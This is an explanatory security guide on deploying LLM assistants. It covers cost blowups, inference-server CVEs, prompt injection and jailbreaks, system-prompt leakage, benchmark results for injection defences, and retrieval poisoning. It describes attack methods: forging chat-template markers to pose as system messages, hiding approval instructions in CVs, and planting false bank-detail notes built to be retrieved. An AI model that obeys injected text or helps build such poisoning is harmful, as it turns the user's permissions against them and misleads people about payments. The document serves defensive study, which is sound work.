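The simplest rule is to give the model only to people who are allowed to read everything in its training data. If that's too restrictive, the team can remove names and secrets from the data, delete duplicates, and move facts that change often to a searchable store. It can also plant invented records in the training data, each with a random number, and check whether the trained model assigns those numbers a higher probability than random numbers that weren't in the data. This measures memorisation without exposing a real customer's details. The model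 may also invent a convincing record, so an investigator has to compare any suspected leak with the training data.

### Running out of money or capacity

Providers usually charge separately for input and output tokens:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Suppose the assistant arranges a meeting in six calls. The first call has 10,000 input tokens, each later call has 1,000 more than the one before, and the model generates 300 tokens per call. The job costs about 34 cents.

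Now suppose the calendar service is down and the model keeps retrying. The application resends the whole history with each call, so the total cost grows faster than the number of calls. After 150 calls, the same job has cost $51.60. If the company runs it overnight for 200 employees, the bill reaches $10,320 by morning without an attacker.

| Case | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
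| One normal meeting request | 6 | 75,000 | 1,800 | $0.34 |
| The same request stuck in a loop | 150 | 12.7 million | 45,000 | $51.60 |
| The loop for 200 employees | 30,000 | 2.5 billion | 9 million | $10,320 |
| An attacker for one day | 86,400 | 8.6 billion | 864 million | $51,840 |

At Anthropic's cache prices, prompt caching would cut the cost of the stuck job from $51.60 to about $4.20, provided each call comes within five minutes of the last. A team that turns caching off to prevent leaks would lose that saving.

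In the last row, an attacker has stolen the application's key or found an assistant that the company left open on a public website. The attacker sends one request per second, each with 100,000 tokens of uncached text, and gets 10,000 tokens back. Each request costs the company 60 cents. A limit of 60 requests per minute would allow all of these requests, so the limit has to be on tokens or spending. A short question can also be expensive if it makes a reasoning model generate thousands of hidden tokens, which the provider bills as output.

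The application should cap the calls per task, the output length and each user's daily spending, and stop after repeated errors from the same tool. A spending alert is too slow to control an overnight job. A hard limit for the whole company protects the budget, but an attacker could use up that limit and shut the assistant down for everyone, so each user needs a separate limit too.

On a company's own server, the same attack uses up memory and time. The processor that held 45 contexts of 10,000 tokens can hold only four of 100,000.

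### Flaws in servers and model files

An inference server is also a network service with ordinary bugs, some of them severe. The vulnerability CVE-2025-32444 affected vLLM when it used an add-on called Mooncake to move cached data between machines. vLLM accepted data over an unprotected connection in *pickle*, a Python format that can run code when a program opens it. Anyone who could reach that connection could take over the server without sending the model a prompt.

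Other flaws were in code that handles ordinary requests. CVE-2025-62164 was in a vLLM feature that let users submit a prompt as ready-made vectors. Malformed vectors could crash the server and possibly let an attacker run code. In CVE-2026-22778, an invalid image caused vLLM to return an error message containing a memory address, which an attacker could combine with a flaw in an image decoder to run code. vLLM's developers fixed these two flaws in versions 0.11.1 and 0.14.1, and the earlier one in 0.8.5. A filter that looks for hostile instructions would not have stopped any of these attacks, but running vLLM on a private network under a low-privilege account and installing updates promptly would have limited the damage.

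Model files carry a similar danger. Many older ones use pickle, a format that can run an attacker's code when the file is loaded. PyTorch, the most common software for building models, has a setting that is meant to load only the numbers, but in versions up to 2.5.1 a crafted file could run code despite that setting (CVE-2025-32434). The *safetensors* format is safer because it stores only numbers and a description of them. But a model download may also include separate Python scripts, which some loaders run if the user allows it. Teams should refuse those scripts by default, record the exact version of each file, and open unfamiliar models on an isolated machine. These precautions do not reveal whether someone trained the model to misbehave.

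### Hosted or self-run

| Concern | Hosted model | Model the company runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cache sharing | The provider sets the boundary; the customer chooses accounts and keys | The company sets it, for example with a salt per department |
| Streamed traffic | The provider decides on padding; the customer can turn streaming off | The company controls both |
| Heavy use | A large bill or refused requests | Slow answers or a crash |
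| Server flaws | The provider patches them, usually out of the customer's sight | The company has to patch them |
| Model files | The provider chooses and loads them | The company chooses and loads them |
| Prompts and logs | They leave the company, under the contract's retention terms | They stay on company systems, where its own administrators may read them |

A company that runs the model in-house doesn't have to trust a provider or the provider's other customers. But it does have to maintain a complicated, fast-changing server, and the vLLM flaws suggest that this is a serious commitment. A company that can't install an urgent update within days is probably safer with a hosted model, a direct account and firm spending limits. One with strict secrecy requirements and a capable infrastructure team may reasonably choose to run the model itself.

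## Why can a model not reliably separate instructions from data?

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the employee's question and the supplier's email as a single sequence of tokens. Training makes the model more likely to follow the developer than the email, but nothing in the model prevents the email from steering the output. An assistant can therefore act on a stranger's message even if the company has patched its server and kept its caches separate.

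### How separate messages become one sequence

An application labels each message it sends to the model with a role. *System* is for the system prompt, *user* for what the employee types, *assistant* for the model's earlier output and *tool* for the result of a tool call. The application code keeps these in separate fields, which look like a boundary, but before inference the serving software joins them with a *chat template*, a fixed pattern that puts a marker at the start and end of each message.

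For the invoice question, the sequence starts with the system prompt, between an opening and a closing marker. The user marker and the question follow, then the assistant marker and the request to open a message, then the tool marker and the supplier's email. A final marker opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Retrieved passages often have no role of their own, because many applications paste them into the user message. The supplier's words then end up under the same marker as the employee's question.

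The markers are usually special tokens with their own numbers in the vocabulary. Developers train the model on many conversations in this format and reward output that obeys the system message and answers the user, so a system marker makes the model more likely to follow the text after it. But the marker and every word of the email are inputs to the same calculation, which scores the next token. When someone without permission tries to open a file, the operating system checks the account and refuses, whatever the request contains. A model has no step that checks a token's role before that token affects the output.

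An attacker can imitate the markers. Serving software should convert marker characters in an email into ordinary text tokens. Otherwise, the sender could close the tool message and open a false system message. A team that runs its own model should test this conversion. Even when the conversion works, an email can still be worded like a system message. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked models trained specifically to resist injected instructions, and most of their automated attacker's attempts worked by posing as system messages.

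### Jailbreaks and two kinds of injection

In a *jailbreak*, the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules, for example by asking for help with a weapon. In *direct prompt injection*, the attacker also types into the chat, but tries to override the application's instructions. A customer might try to make a shop's assistant promise a refund that the system prompt rules out. Jailbreaks and direct injection overlap, and people often use the terms loosely. In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker has no access to the chat and plants text in something the assistant will read, such as an email. The victim is then the user, such as an employee who asked an innocent question.

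Jailbreaks and indirect injection need different defences. A model can refuse a jailbreak outright, since the whole request is the problem. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that refusing is a poor response to indirect injection, because the user's request is legitimate and the contaminated text usually also contains information the user needs. If the assistant stops reading whenever an email contains an instruction, it can't report that the supplier wrote "please pay by 30 June".

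Whether a sentence is an instruction to the assistant also depends on what the employee asked for. If a supplier's email says "Please send me the revised contract" and the employee wanted a summary, the assistant should report the request. If the employee wrote "do what the supplier asks", the same sentence is an instruction. Because the wording is identical, a list of forbidden phrases cannot distinguish the two cases.

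### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Many security staff will recognise this as a form of *SQL injection*, an attack on applications that query SQL databases. Suppose an application looks up invoices by pasting a supplier's name into a SQL query. Someone who controls the name can add SQL commands to it, and the database runs them.

Programmers fix this with *parameterised queries*. The application sends the database a query with a placeholder for the name. It sends the name separately, as a value to compare with stored names, so nothing in the name can add a command. This separation works for every possible input.

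In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C warns that comparing the two is dangerous because a model has no equivalent of the placeholder. A database treats commands and values differently, but a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. For example, if a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, a candidate can hide text in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

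Training makes a model treat instructions and data differently, and the measurements below show that the difference can be large. The post therefore slightly overstates the case when it says that a model makes no distinction at all between them. But the distinction is a learned tendency, like the tendency to give correct due dates, and it can fail on an input unlike those in training.

### The confused deputy

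David C recommends treating prompt injection as a version of an older problem called the *confused deputy*, in which a program with high privileges uses them on behalf of someone who doesn't have them. In the textbook case, a compiler shared by many users has permission to write to the system's billing file. A user without that permission tells the compiler to save its output there. The compiler overwrites the billing records because it has permission to write to the file and never checks whether the user does.

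Programmers can fix the compiler by making it use the user's permissions for any file the user names, and its own permissions only for the billing entries it writes itself. This works because the code can identify which file name came from the user.

The company assistant has the same structure. It can search the mailbox and send mail, but the supplier can't. If the supplier's message leads the model to request a search and forward the results, the application does what the supplier wants, using the employee's permissions. The difference is that a tool request carries no reliable record of whose text caused it, which is why David C calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy".

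The post advises designers to assume that an attacker could use any tool the model can call, and to work out the worst that could happen. If the company can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be a bad use of a language model. Most of the protection then has to come from restrictions outside the model.

### Why a system prompt should hold no secrets

Nothing separates confidential text from text the model may repeat, either. The model can quote, translate or summarise the system prompt as it would an email. Telling it to keep the prompt secret makes a leak less likely, but that instruction is only more text in the same sequence. Nasr and colleagues write that developers began adding short protective instructions to system prompts around the release of GPT-3.5, and that attackers soon learned to cancel them with opposite instructions.

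An output filter can search for the prompt's exact wording, but it would miss a French translation or a series of yes-or-no answers about the contents. The prompt can also leak without an attacker, because the assistant may quote the relevant rule when an employee asks why it refused a request.

Developers should write a system prompt on the assumption that every user will read it. Passwords, access keys and unannounced prices do not belong there. The application code can add the mail server's key when it runs the tool, so the key never enters the context. A rule such as "refunds over €500 need a manager's approval" is harmless to reveal if the payment code enforces it. If the rule appears only in the prompt, a user who can make the model ignore it will get the refund without approval.

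### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Developers have tried to add the missing separation between instructions and data by marking untrusted text, training the model to rank instructions by source, or using a second model to detect attacks.

How strong these defences appear depends heavily on how they are tested. A *static* attack is text written in advance, often against an older model. An *adaptive* attacker sees how the system responds and revises the text. Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. Each attack was a loop that proposed a text, tried it on the system, scored the result and used the score to choose the next text. The attacker was a mathematical optimiser in some runs, and in others a model trained by trial and error or a search guided by a language model. The researchers also held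 an online competition with over 500 participants.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The researchers compared the automated search with human participants on a subset of tasks. The search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers picked the method they thought most likely to beat each defence, set no tight limit on computing power, and gave the attacker the filters' confidence scores. Someone emailing the company assistant would not see those scores, and might not even learn whether an attempt had worked. However, an attacker who knows which product the company uses may be able to buy it and practise on it. The success rates also can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers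 tested each defence with the test from its original paper.

On small models, the gap between static and adaptive tests looks less extreme. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared defences on Qwen3-4B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop. Averaged across defences, the strongest static attack succeeded in 21.7% of cases and the strongest adaptive attack in 41.8%. But the static figure covers 420 cases, while the adaptive figure covers only 40 that were known to be vulnerable, so some of the difference comes from using cases that were harder to defend.

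### Marking untrusted text

*Spotlighting*, a method from Microsoft, marks the untrusted part of the context, for example by surrounding it with special characters, and tells the model to treat it as data. *Sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the legitimate task comes last in the context. Both add little overhead and require no change to the model.

Nasr and colleagues tested spotlighting and sandwiching on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. Their adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both methods, and people in the competition produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. One reason is that injected text can present the attacker's action as a step needed to complete the user's request,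 and repeating the request then helps little.

He et al. found smaller benefits even against static attacks. On Qwen3-4B, spotlighting reduced the average success rate of five such attacks from 33.3% to 29.1%, and sandwiching reduced it to 17.1%. Spotlighting made almost no difference against an attack that imitates role markers, which succeeded 45.7% of the time, compared with 46.2% against the unprotected model. The developer's markers and the attacker's imitations are tokens in the same sequence.

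### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, in which the system message outranks the user and the user outranks anything in a tool result. They train the model on examples in which these sources conflict and reward it for following the higher-ranked one.

OpenAI trained its open model GPT-OSS-20B in this way. He and colleagues attacked the model with no other defence in place, and static attacks succeeded in 47.3% of AgentDojo cases. An adaptive search with up to 248 tries per task hijacked it in 37 of 40 tasks. That result overstates the rate on ordinary work, because the researchers chose those 40 tasks on the basis that static attacks had already beaten another unprotected model on them. It still shows that a built-in ranking can offer very little resistance.

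Meta-SecAlign, a defence that trains a model to prefer responses that ignore injected instructions, gave very different results in two studies. Nasr and colleagues raised the attack success rate to 96%, from the 2% its developers had reported. In a study by He and colleagues, a small attacking model hijacked a version built on Llama 3.1 8B in only 5 of 40 tasks. The second result is weaker evidence for the defence than it seems, because the same attack hijacked the version without Meta-SecAlign in only 7. Unprotected Llama completed just 40% of ordinary tasks even when it wasn't under attack. An agent that often fails at its user's tasks will probably fail at many of the attacker's too, so a low hijack rate can simply mean that the model is weak.

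### Detection filters

A filter is a separate, usually smaller model that reads incoming text and labels it safe or hostile. A company can add one without changing the main model. But the filter is also a trained model, so an attacker can search for text that it misclassifies.

Attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against three filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) and 71% of the time against a fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful texts looked like routine notes about office procedure, so a filter strict enough to block them would also block a lot of legitimate mail. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. David C is warier of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

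MELON, another detection method, runs the task a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the same tool calls appear again, they probably came from an instruction in the retrieved text. The adaptive search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

Filters can also stop the assistant from doing its job. He and colleagues measured this on Qwen3-4B under static attack:

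| Defence | Attack succeeded | User's task completed during attack | User's task completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| MELON (second run) | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |

PIGuard blocked most of the attacks, but it discards the whole flagged result, including the invoice the user asked about. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the assistant could do so by sending mail that sets off the filter.

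A filter's published score may also overstate how well it works. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that PIGuard's training data contains 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half of a benchmark called BIPIA, but none of the attacks in the test half. A buyer would need to know which half a vendor used to score the filter. The training data also includes shortened versions of 53 of the 62 attack instructions from another benchmark, InjecAgent.

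### More training attacks can produce a weaker defence

Developers increasingly automate the attacks they use to train agents. They reward an attacking model whenever it hijacks the agent, collect the texts that worked and train the agent to resist them. A larger collection may not produce a safer agent.

He and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with two existing attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both attacked Qwen3-4B on 560 simulated tasks. PISmith hijacked the model in 69% of them and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer hijacked it in 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each set of successful attacks, using reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They tested both copies on the 40 hard AgentDojo tasks with three attacks not used in training and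 counted each copy's worst result. The copy trained on the larger set was hijacked in 19 tasks and the other in 11.

The result depends on the training method. When the researchers trained the same model to copy recorded examples of good behaviour, training on the larger collection led to slightly fewer hijacks, 5 against 6. On Llama 3.1 8B, the larger collection did worse by one task under one method and by two under the other. A gap of one or two tasks in 40 could easily be chance, and even the gap of eight isn't conclusive. The study shows that the number of attacks collected is a poor guide to how safe the trained agent will be.

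The researchers suspect that the attack generators kept rewording a few successful ideas. An attacking model that finds something that works can earn the same reward by rewording it. The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, uses a language model to describe the strategy behind each successful attack, and gives an extra reward when a new attack doesn't fit the known strategies. It collected 8,299 attacks from Qwen3-4B, the largest set of the three. Attacks succeeded against agents trained on this set in the same two ways in 8 and 1 of the 40 tasks, so the variety of attacks may matter more than their number. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that variety is the only cause, or compared the language model's judgements about strategies with human judgements.

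The complete method also trains the agent to make two checks before each action. The agent looks for any instruction in the latest tool result, then checks that each planned tool call serves a goal the user set. A tool result may supply facts for that goal but may not add a new one. After this training, static attacks on AgentDojo succeeded in under 0.5% of cases on average for three of the four models tested, and in 2.2% for GPT-OSS-20B. Performance without attacks barely changed. Qwen3.6-27B, the most capable of the four, completed 92.8% of tasks, down from 93.8% before the training.

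Adaptive attacks with about 250 tries per task still sometimes succeeded against the three trained models on which the researchers ran them. The stronger attack hijacked Llama in 1 of the 40 tasks, Qwen3.6-27B in 2 and GPT-OSS-20B in 4. For GPT-OSS-20B, that is down from 37, a very large improvement on tasks chosen to be difficult. But 4 in 40 is a small count, and if the tasks were a random sample of similarly hard ones, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 24%. The attacking model was also small, with about 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so a better attacker might succeed considerably more often.

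### What developers report about their own models

Companies that sell models publish some injection results in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany a release. Anthropic included such tests in the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded in 16.5% of cases against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

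OpenAI describes the same generation of its models very differently. *GPT-Red* (2026), its account of an automated attacker that improves by playing against defending models, says that training with this attacker made GPT-5.6 "highly robust" to prompt injection. Yet on the benchmark in Anthropic's card, GPT-5.6 Sol did barely better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, at 20.8%. Each company has an interest in the result, and the two may have used quite different attacks, so a buyer choosing between these models would need an independent test.

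Gray Swan's public competition comes closer to a neutral test. The paper on it by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) has co-authors from the British and American governments' AI testing institutes as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The competition tested whether attackers could hijack an agent without the user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that at least one attack succeeded against each model.

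The setting can change a model's results as much as a new version does. The technology news site VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards. VentureBeat also reports that when Anthropic used an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, single attempts succeeded 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with safeguards. The rate without safeguards is about 14 times the same model's single-attempt rate on the other Gray Swan benchmark.

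The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers failed against Opus 5 in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. It also notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be completely solved.

An attack success rate of zero can depend on which model is attacking. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon with its external safeguards turned off. When weaker Gemini models attacked, Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios, even after 150 tries in each. When Argon attacked itself, it resisted in 87 scenarios at 150 tries and in 66 at the full budget of up to 320. Three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted in only one scenario at the full budget.

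The attacker's goals in that test were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, such as recording a blood pressure reading while the user was booking a tutor. The researchers chose them because a model that has accepted injected text as an instruction may still refuse a harmful action because of the harm. The test therefore measures more directly whether a model keeps to its user's task. It doesn't show that 34% of real thefts would succeed, although a sensitive action can consist of steps that each look harmless. With Google's external safeguards on, the same kind of attacker beat an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, in 6 of 80 AgentDojo tasks within 25 tries.

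| Model | Test, and who published the result | Attempts allowed | Attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards; Anthropic | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark; Anthropic | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark; Anthropic | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark; Anthropic | 15 | 20.0% |
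| Gemini 4 Argon | Harmless goals, no external safeguards; Google DeepMind | 150 / up to 320 | 13% / 34% |

Only the three Gray Swan rows can be compared with each other, because the others differ in tasks, attackers and safeguards as well as in the model.

A prompt injection success rate means little without the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for that older model of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The measured rates rise more slowly, probably because attacks almost always fail in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others. A company can't tell in advance which kind of scenario its own mailbox resembles.

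### What the lower rates are worth

Training does make these attacks succeed less often. On the same benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts less than half as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8, and PIPETTE's training protected agents against attacks they hadn't seen. An attacker who sends the same crude message to thousands of companies will probably get much less from a model with this sort of training, while one who targets a single company has to spend more time and make more attempts. David C suggests logging failed tool calls, because an attacker who is still refining the text may produce some before succeeding.

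None of these results establishes a security boundary. Suppose an attacker sends the same email to 5,000 employees, each with an assistant that follows such messages 0.2% of the time. On average, ten assistants would follow it, but the actual number could be zero or far higher because every copy contains the same text and the assistants would tend to fail together. A correctly parameterised query would stop a malicious supplier name every time, even if the attacker rewrote it.

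Ten failures may be tolerable if the assistant can only draft replies for employees to read, but one failure is enough to leak a confidential contract if the assistant can send mail without asking.

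## How does retrieval choose what the model reads, and how can it go wrong?

A supplier's email can mislead the assistant only if the application puts it in the context. When the application searches a mailbox or a shared drive, a similarity ranking largely decides which passages the model reads. The ranking measures how closely a passage matches the question, not whether it is true, up to date or meant for the person asking.

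### From a folder of files to a few passages

Before anyone asks a question, the application collects files and mail, extracts the text and splits it into *chunks*, passages of perhaps a few hundred words. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes chunk size as a compromise. A large chunk mixes several subjects and hides the main point, while a small one can lose its meaning. Suppose the supplier's name is on page one of a contract and "payment is due within 30 days" is on page six. A chunk that holds only the payment sentence could be about any supplier, so many systems add the file's title to every chunk.

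An *embedding model*, usually much smaller than the model that writes the answer, then turns each chunk into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. The application stores the embeddings in an *index*, a database built for searching by similarity. It usually stores each embedding with the chunk's text, the file name, the date and a record of who may read the file.

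When the employee asks a question, the application embeds that too, and the index returns the *k* chunks with the highest scores, where *k* is often as low as five. Comparing the question with millions of chunks would be slow, so most large indexes search only the most promising region and occasionally miss a good match. According to Mu and colleagues, mainstream systems now combine this search with keyword search, which helps with details such as invoice numbers that embeddings tend not to distinguish clearly.

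Many systems then run a *reranker*, a model that reads the question and one candidate chunk together and gives the pair a new score. This is more accurate than comparing two embeddings made separately, but too slow to run on the whole store, so the reranker only reorders a shortlist. The application also has to remove anything the employee isn't allowed to read, either before or after the search. It then copies the remaining chunks into the context.

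The most common similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

$$\cos(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{|q|\,|d|}$$

If both vectors have length 1, their cosine similarity is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the question has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and document A has (0.6, 0.8). The score for A is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. If somebody plants a text that copies the question word for word, it has the same embedding as the question and scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1, so it ranks above A. The application keeps two results.

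| Text | Embedding | Score | Kept before planting | Kept after planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted copy of the question | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 | – | Yes |
| Document A | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | Yes | Yes |
| Document B | (1, 0) | 0.80 | Yes | No |

The planted text ranks first and pushes out document B, which may have been the only one with the right due date. Nobody changed or deleted B, and it would still come up if the employee searched the drive by hand.

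### Wrong answers with no attacker

The same ranking causes errors in ordinary use. A chunk with the answer can score just below the cut-off because it uses different words from the question, or because splitting the document separated the date from the supplier's name. The model then receives five passages on roughly the right subject, none of which contains the answer, and may well give an answer they don't support.

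Baseline tests in attack research give some idea of how often these systems fail without an attack. In *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), a system using PaLM 2, an older Google model, answered 70% to 83% of questions correctly, depending on the question set. The researchers did not separate search failures from the model's own mistakes, and a current model would probably do better. *RAGuard* (2026) reports on the search alone. With no planted texts in the store, its basic retriever had a recall of 28% in the top five, meaning that the first five results missed most of the relevant passages. That is a weak retriever, but a better answering model would not have recovered the missing passages.

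Outdated passages are harder to notice. Last year's invoice and this year's have almost the same wording and therefore almost the same embeddings, and cosine similarity doesn't favour the newer one. The index itself can also be out of date. If it updates overnight, a correction saved this morning won't appear in answers until tomorrow. The application can store each file's date and filter or sort by it, which works well for invoices but less well for a policy whose 2022 version is still in force.

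An answer can also misstate its sources. The model generates citations the same way it generates any other text, so it can link a claim to a real file that doesn't contain it, or combine the amount from one invoice with the date from another. Application code can check that the cited file was retrieved and that any quoted sentence appears in it. Judging whether the passage supports the claim requires interpreting its meaning, so for a payment, a person probably needs to open the file.

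### Permissions on the copy

An index is a copy of the company's documents, and the drive's access checks don't protect that copy. This can lead to oversharing, even without an attacker. If the application fills the index through a service account that can open everything, and then doesn't filter results by each user's permissions, an employee who asks when salaries are paid could get a passage from the directors' pay review.

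Oversharing can also happen when the filter exists but the index is out of date. Suppose a manager restricts a file at 9 a.m. and the index copies permissions at midnight. For 15 hours, the assistant will still show the file to people who can no longer open it. Deletion has the same problem. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 demonstration in which Microsoft 365 Copilot exposed content from a supposedly deleted confidential document.

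Even a perfect filter only enforces existing permissions. Most companies have files that somebody shared with everyone by mistake and that nobody has noticed since. A good search tool will find them, which is a strong reason to clean up broad sharing before connecting an assistant to the drive.

The application can apply permissions before or after the search. If it filters first, the search covers only chunks whose stored permissions include this employee. The employee then gets the best five passages they are allowed to read, and confidential text never reaches the reranker or its logs. But the permissions stored in the index may be hours old, and some indexes become slower or less accurate when the filter excludes most of their contents.

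Filtering after the search means ranking everything and then dropping whatever the employee may not read. The application can check the few results against the drive itself, so the permissions are current. The drawback is that there may be nothing left. If the employee can read 10% of the documents and each of the top five is equally likely to be readable, the chance that the filter removes all five is

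0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, or 59%.

The application would have to fetch about 50 candidates to end up with five on average. The gaps can also leak information, because an assistant that replies "I found documents but you can't open them" confirms that they exist.

Most companies are better off doing both. The application filters before the search, so that the results are useful, and then checks the few passages it finds against the drive before adding them to the context. This takes a few quick lookups per question. If the drive doesn't respond, the application should leave the passage out rather than add it with an instruction to keep it from this employee.

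Authorisation checks have to cover every route to a document. Some retrieval systems follow links from one document to related ones, so a search that starts from a permitted file can end at a forbidden one. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a defence that checks authorisation at each link.

### Planting false facts

The attacks described so far work only if the model obeys the attacker, but an attacker who can add text to the store doesn't need that. Suppose an outsider gets a note into the shared drive saying that a supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. When an employee asks where to send the payment, the search returns the note and the model accurately reports the new account number. A filter that looks for instructions won't catch the note, because it contains none. Training the model to ignore commands in documents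 doesn't help either, because the model is supposed to take facts from documents.

Researchers call this *knowledge poisoning*. Zou and colleagues describe its requirements in PoisonedRAG, an attack from early 2024. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then writes a text that must meet two conditions. Under the *retrieval condition*, the text must score high enough to be among the *k* results. Under the *generation condition*, the model must give the attacker's answer when it reads the text.

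The conditions can conflict, as the cosine example suggests. A copy of the question has the highest possible score but contains no false answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, one for each condition. One part was a short false passage written by a language model. The other was the question itself if the attacker knew nothing about the embedding model. An attacker with a copy of the embedding model could instead optimise that part to raise the score.

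They tested the attack on 100 factual questions from Natural Questions, a public set, with a store of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. They planted five texts per question, and the system retrieved five. Comparing the full attack with its separate parts shows why both conditions matter:

| What the attacker planted | Share of the planted texts retrieved | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
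| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| The question followed by the false passage | 96% | 97% |

Planting false facts worked better here than planting an instruction, partly because the search found the false facts more often. On HotpotQA, another question set, the search found nearly all copies of the false passage without extra help.

The size of the store gave almost no protection. With 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack still succeeded 95% of the time on the same questions, because an attacker only has to outweigh the few documents relevant to one question. Retrieving more than five passages did reduce the success rate, because legitimate passages filled the extra places.

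Zou and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the question, but the attacker often doesn't need its exact wording. The attack still succeeded 87% of the time when they had a model reword each question before the search. Some questions are easy to predict, such as "what are the supplier's bank details?" The attacker must also be able to add text to the store, but anyone with the address of an indexed mailbox can do that by sending an email.

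These results, including the 97%, are for models from 2023 and are now out of date, but later work suggests that the problem remains. *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on HotpotQA with three small open models and no defence, and it succeeded about 90% of the time. The study didn't include the large commercial models that many companies use.

### Attacks with a single document

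Five texts making the same false claim look suspicious, so later attackers have tried to use only one. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which plants one text per question. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version, in which a single document presents the old answer as formerly correct, invents events that changed it, and names several authorities that supposedly accept the new one. A false notice that a supplier has changed banks would fit this pattern easily, since real notices also mention the old details.

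ToxicRAG succeeded on 86% to 91% of Natural Questions items, 74% to 80% of HotpotQA items and 61% to 63% of MS-MARCO items. When limited to one document, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 30% to 46% of Natural Questions items. ToxicRAG's documents often ranked lower in the search results than PoisonedRAG's, but they changed the model's answer more often.

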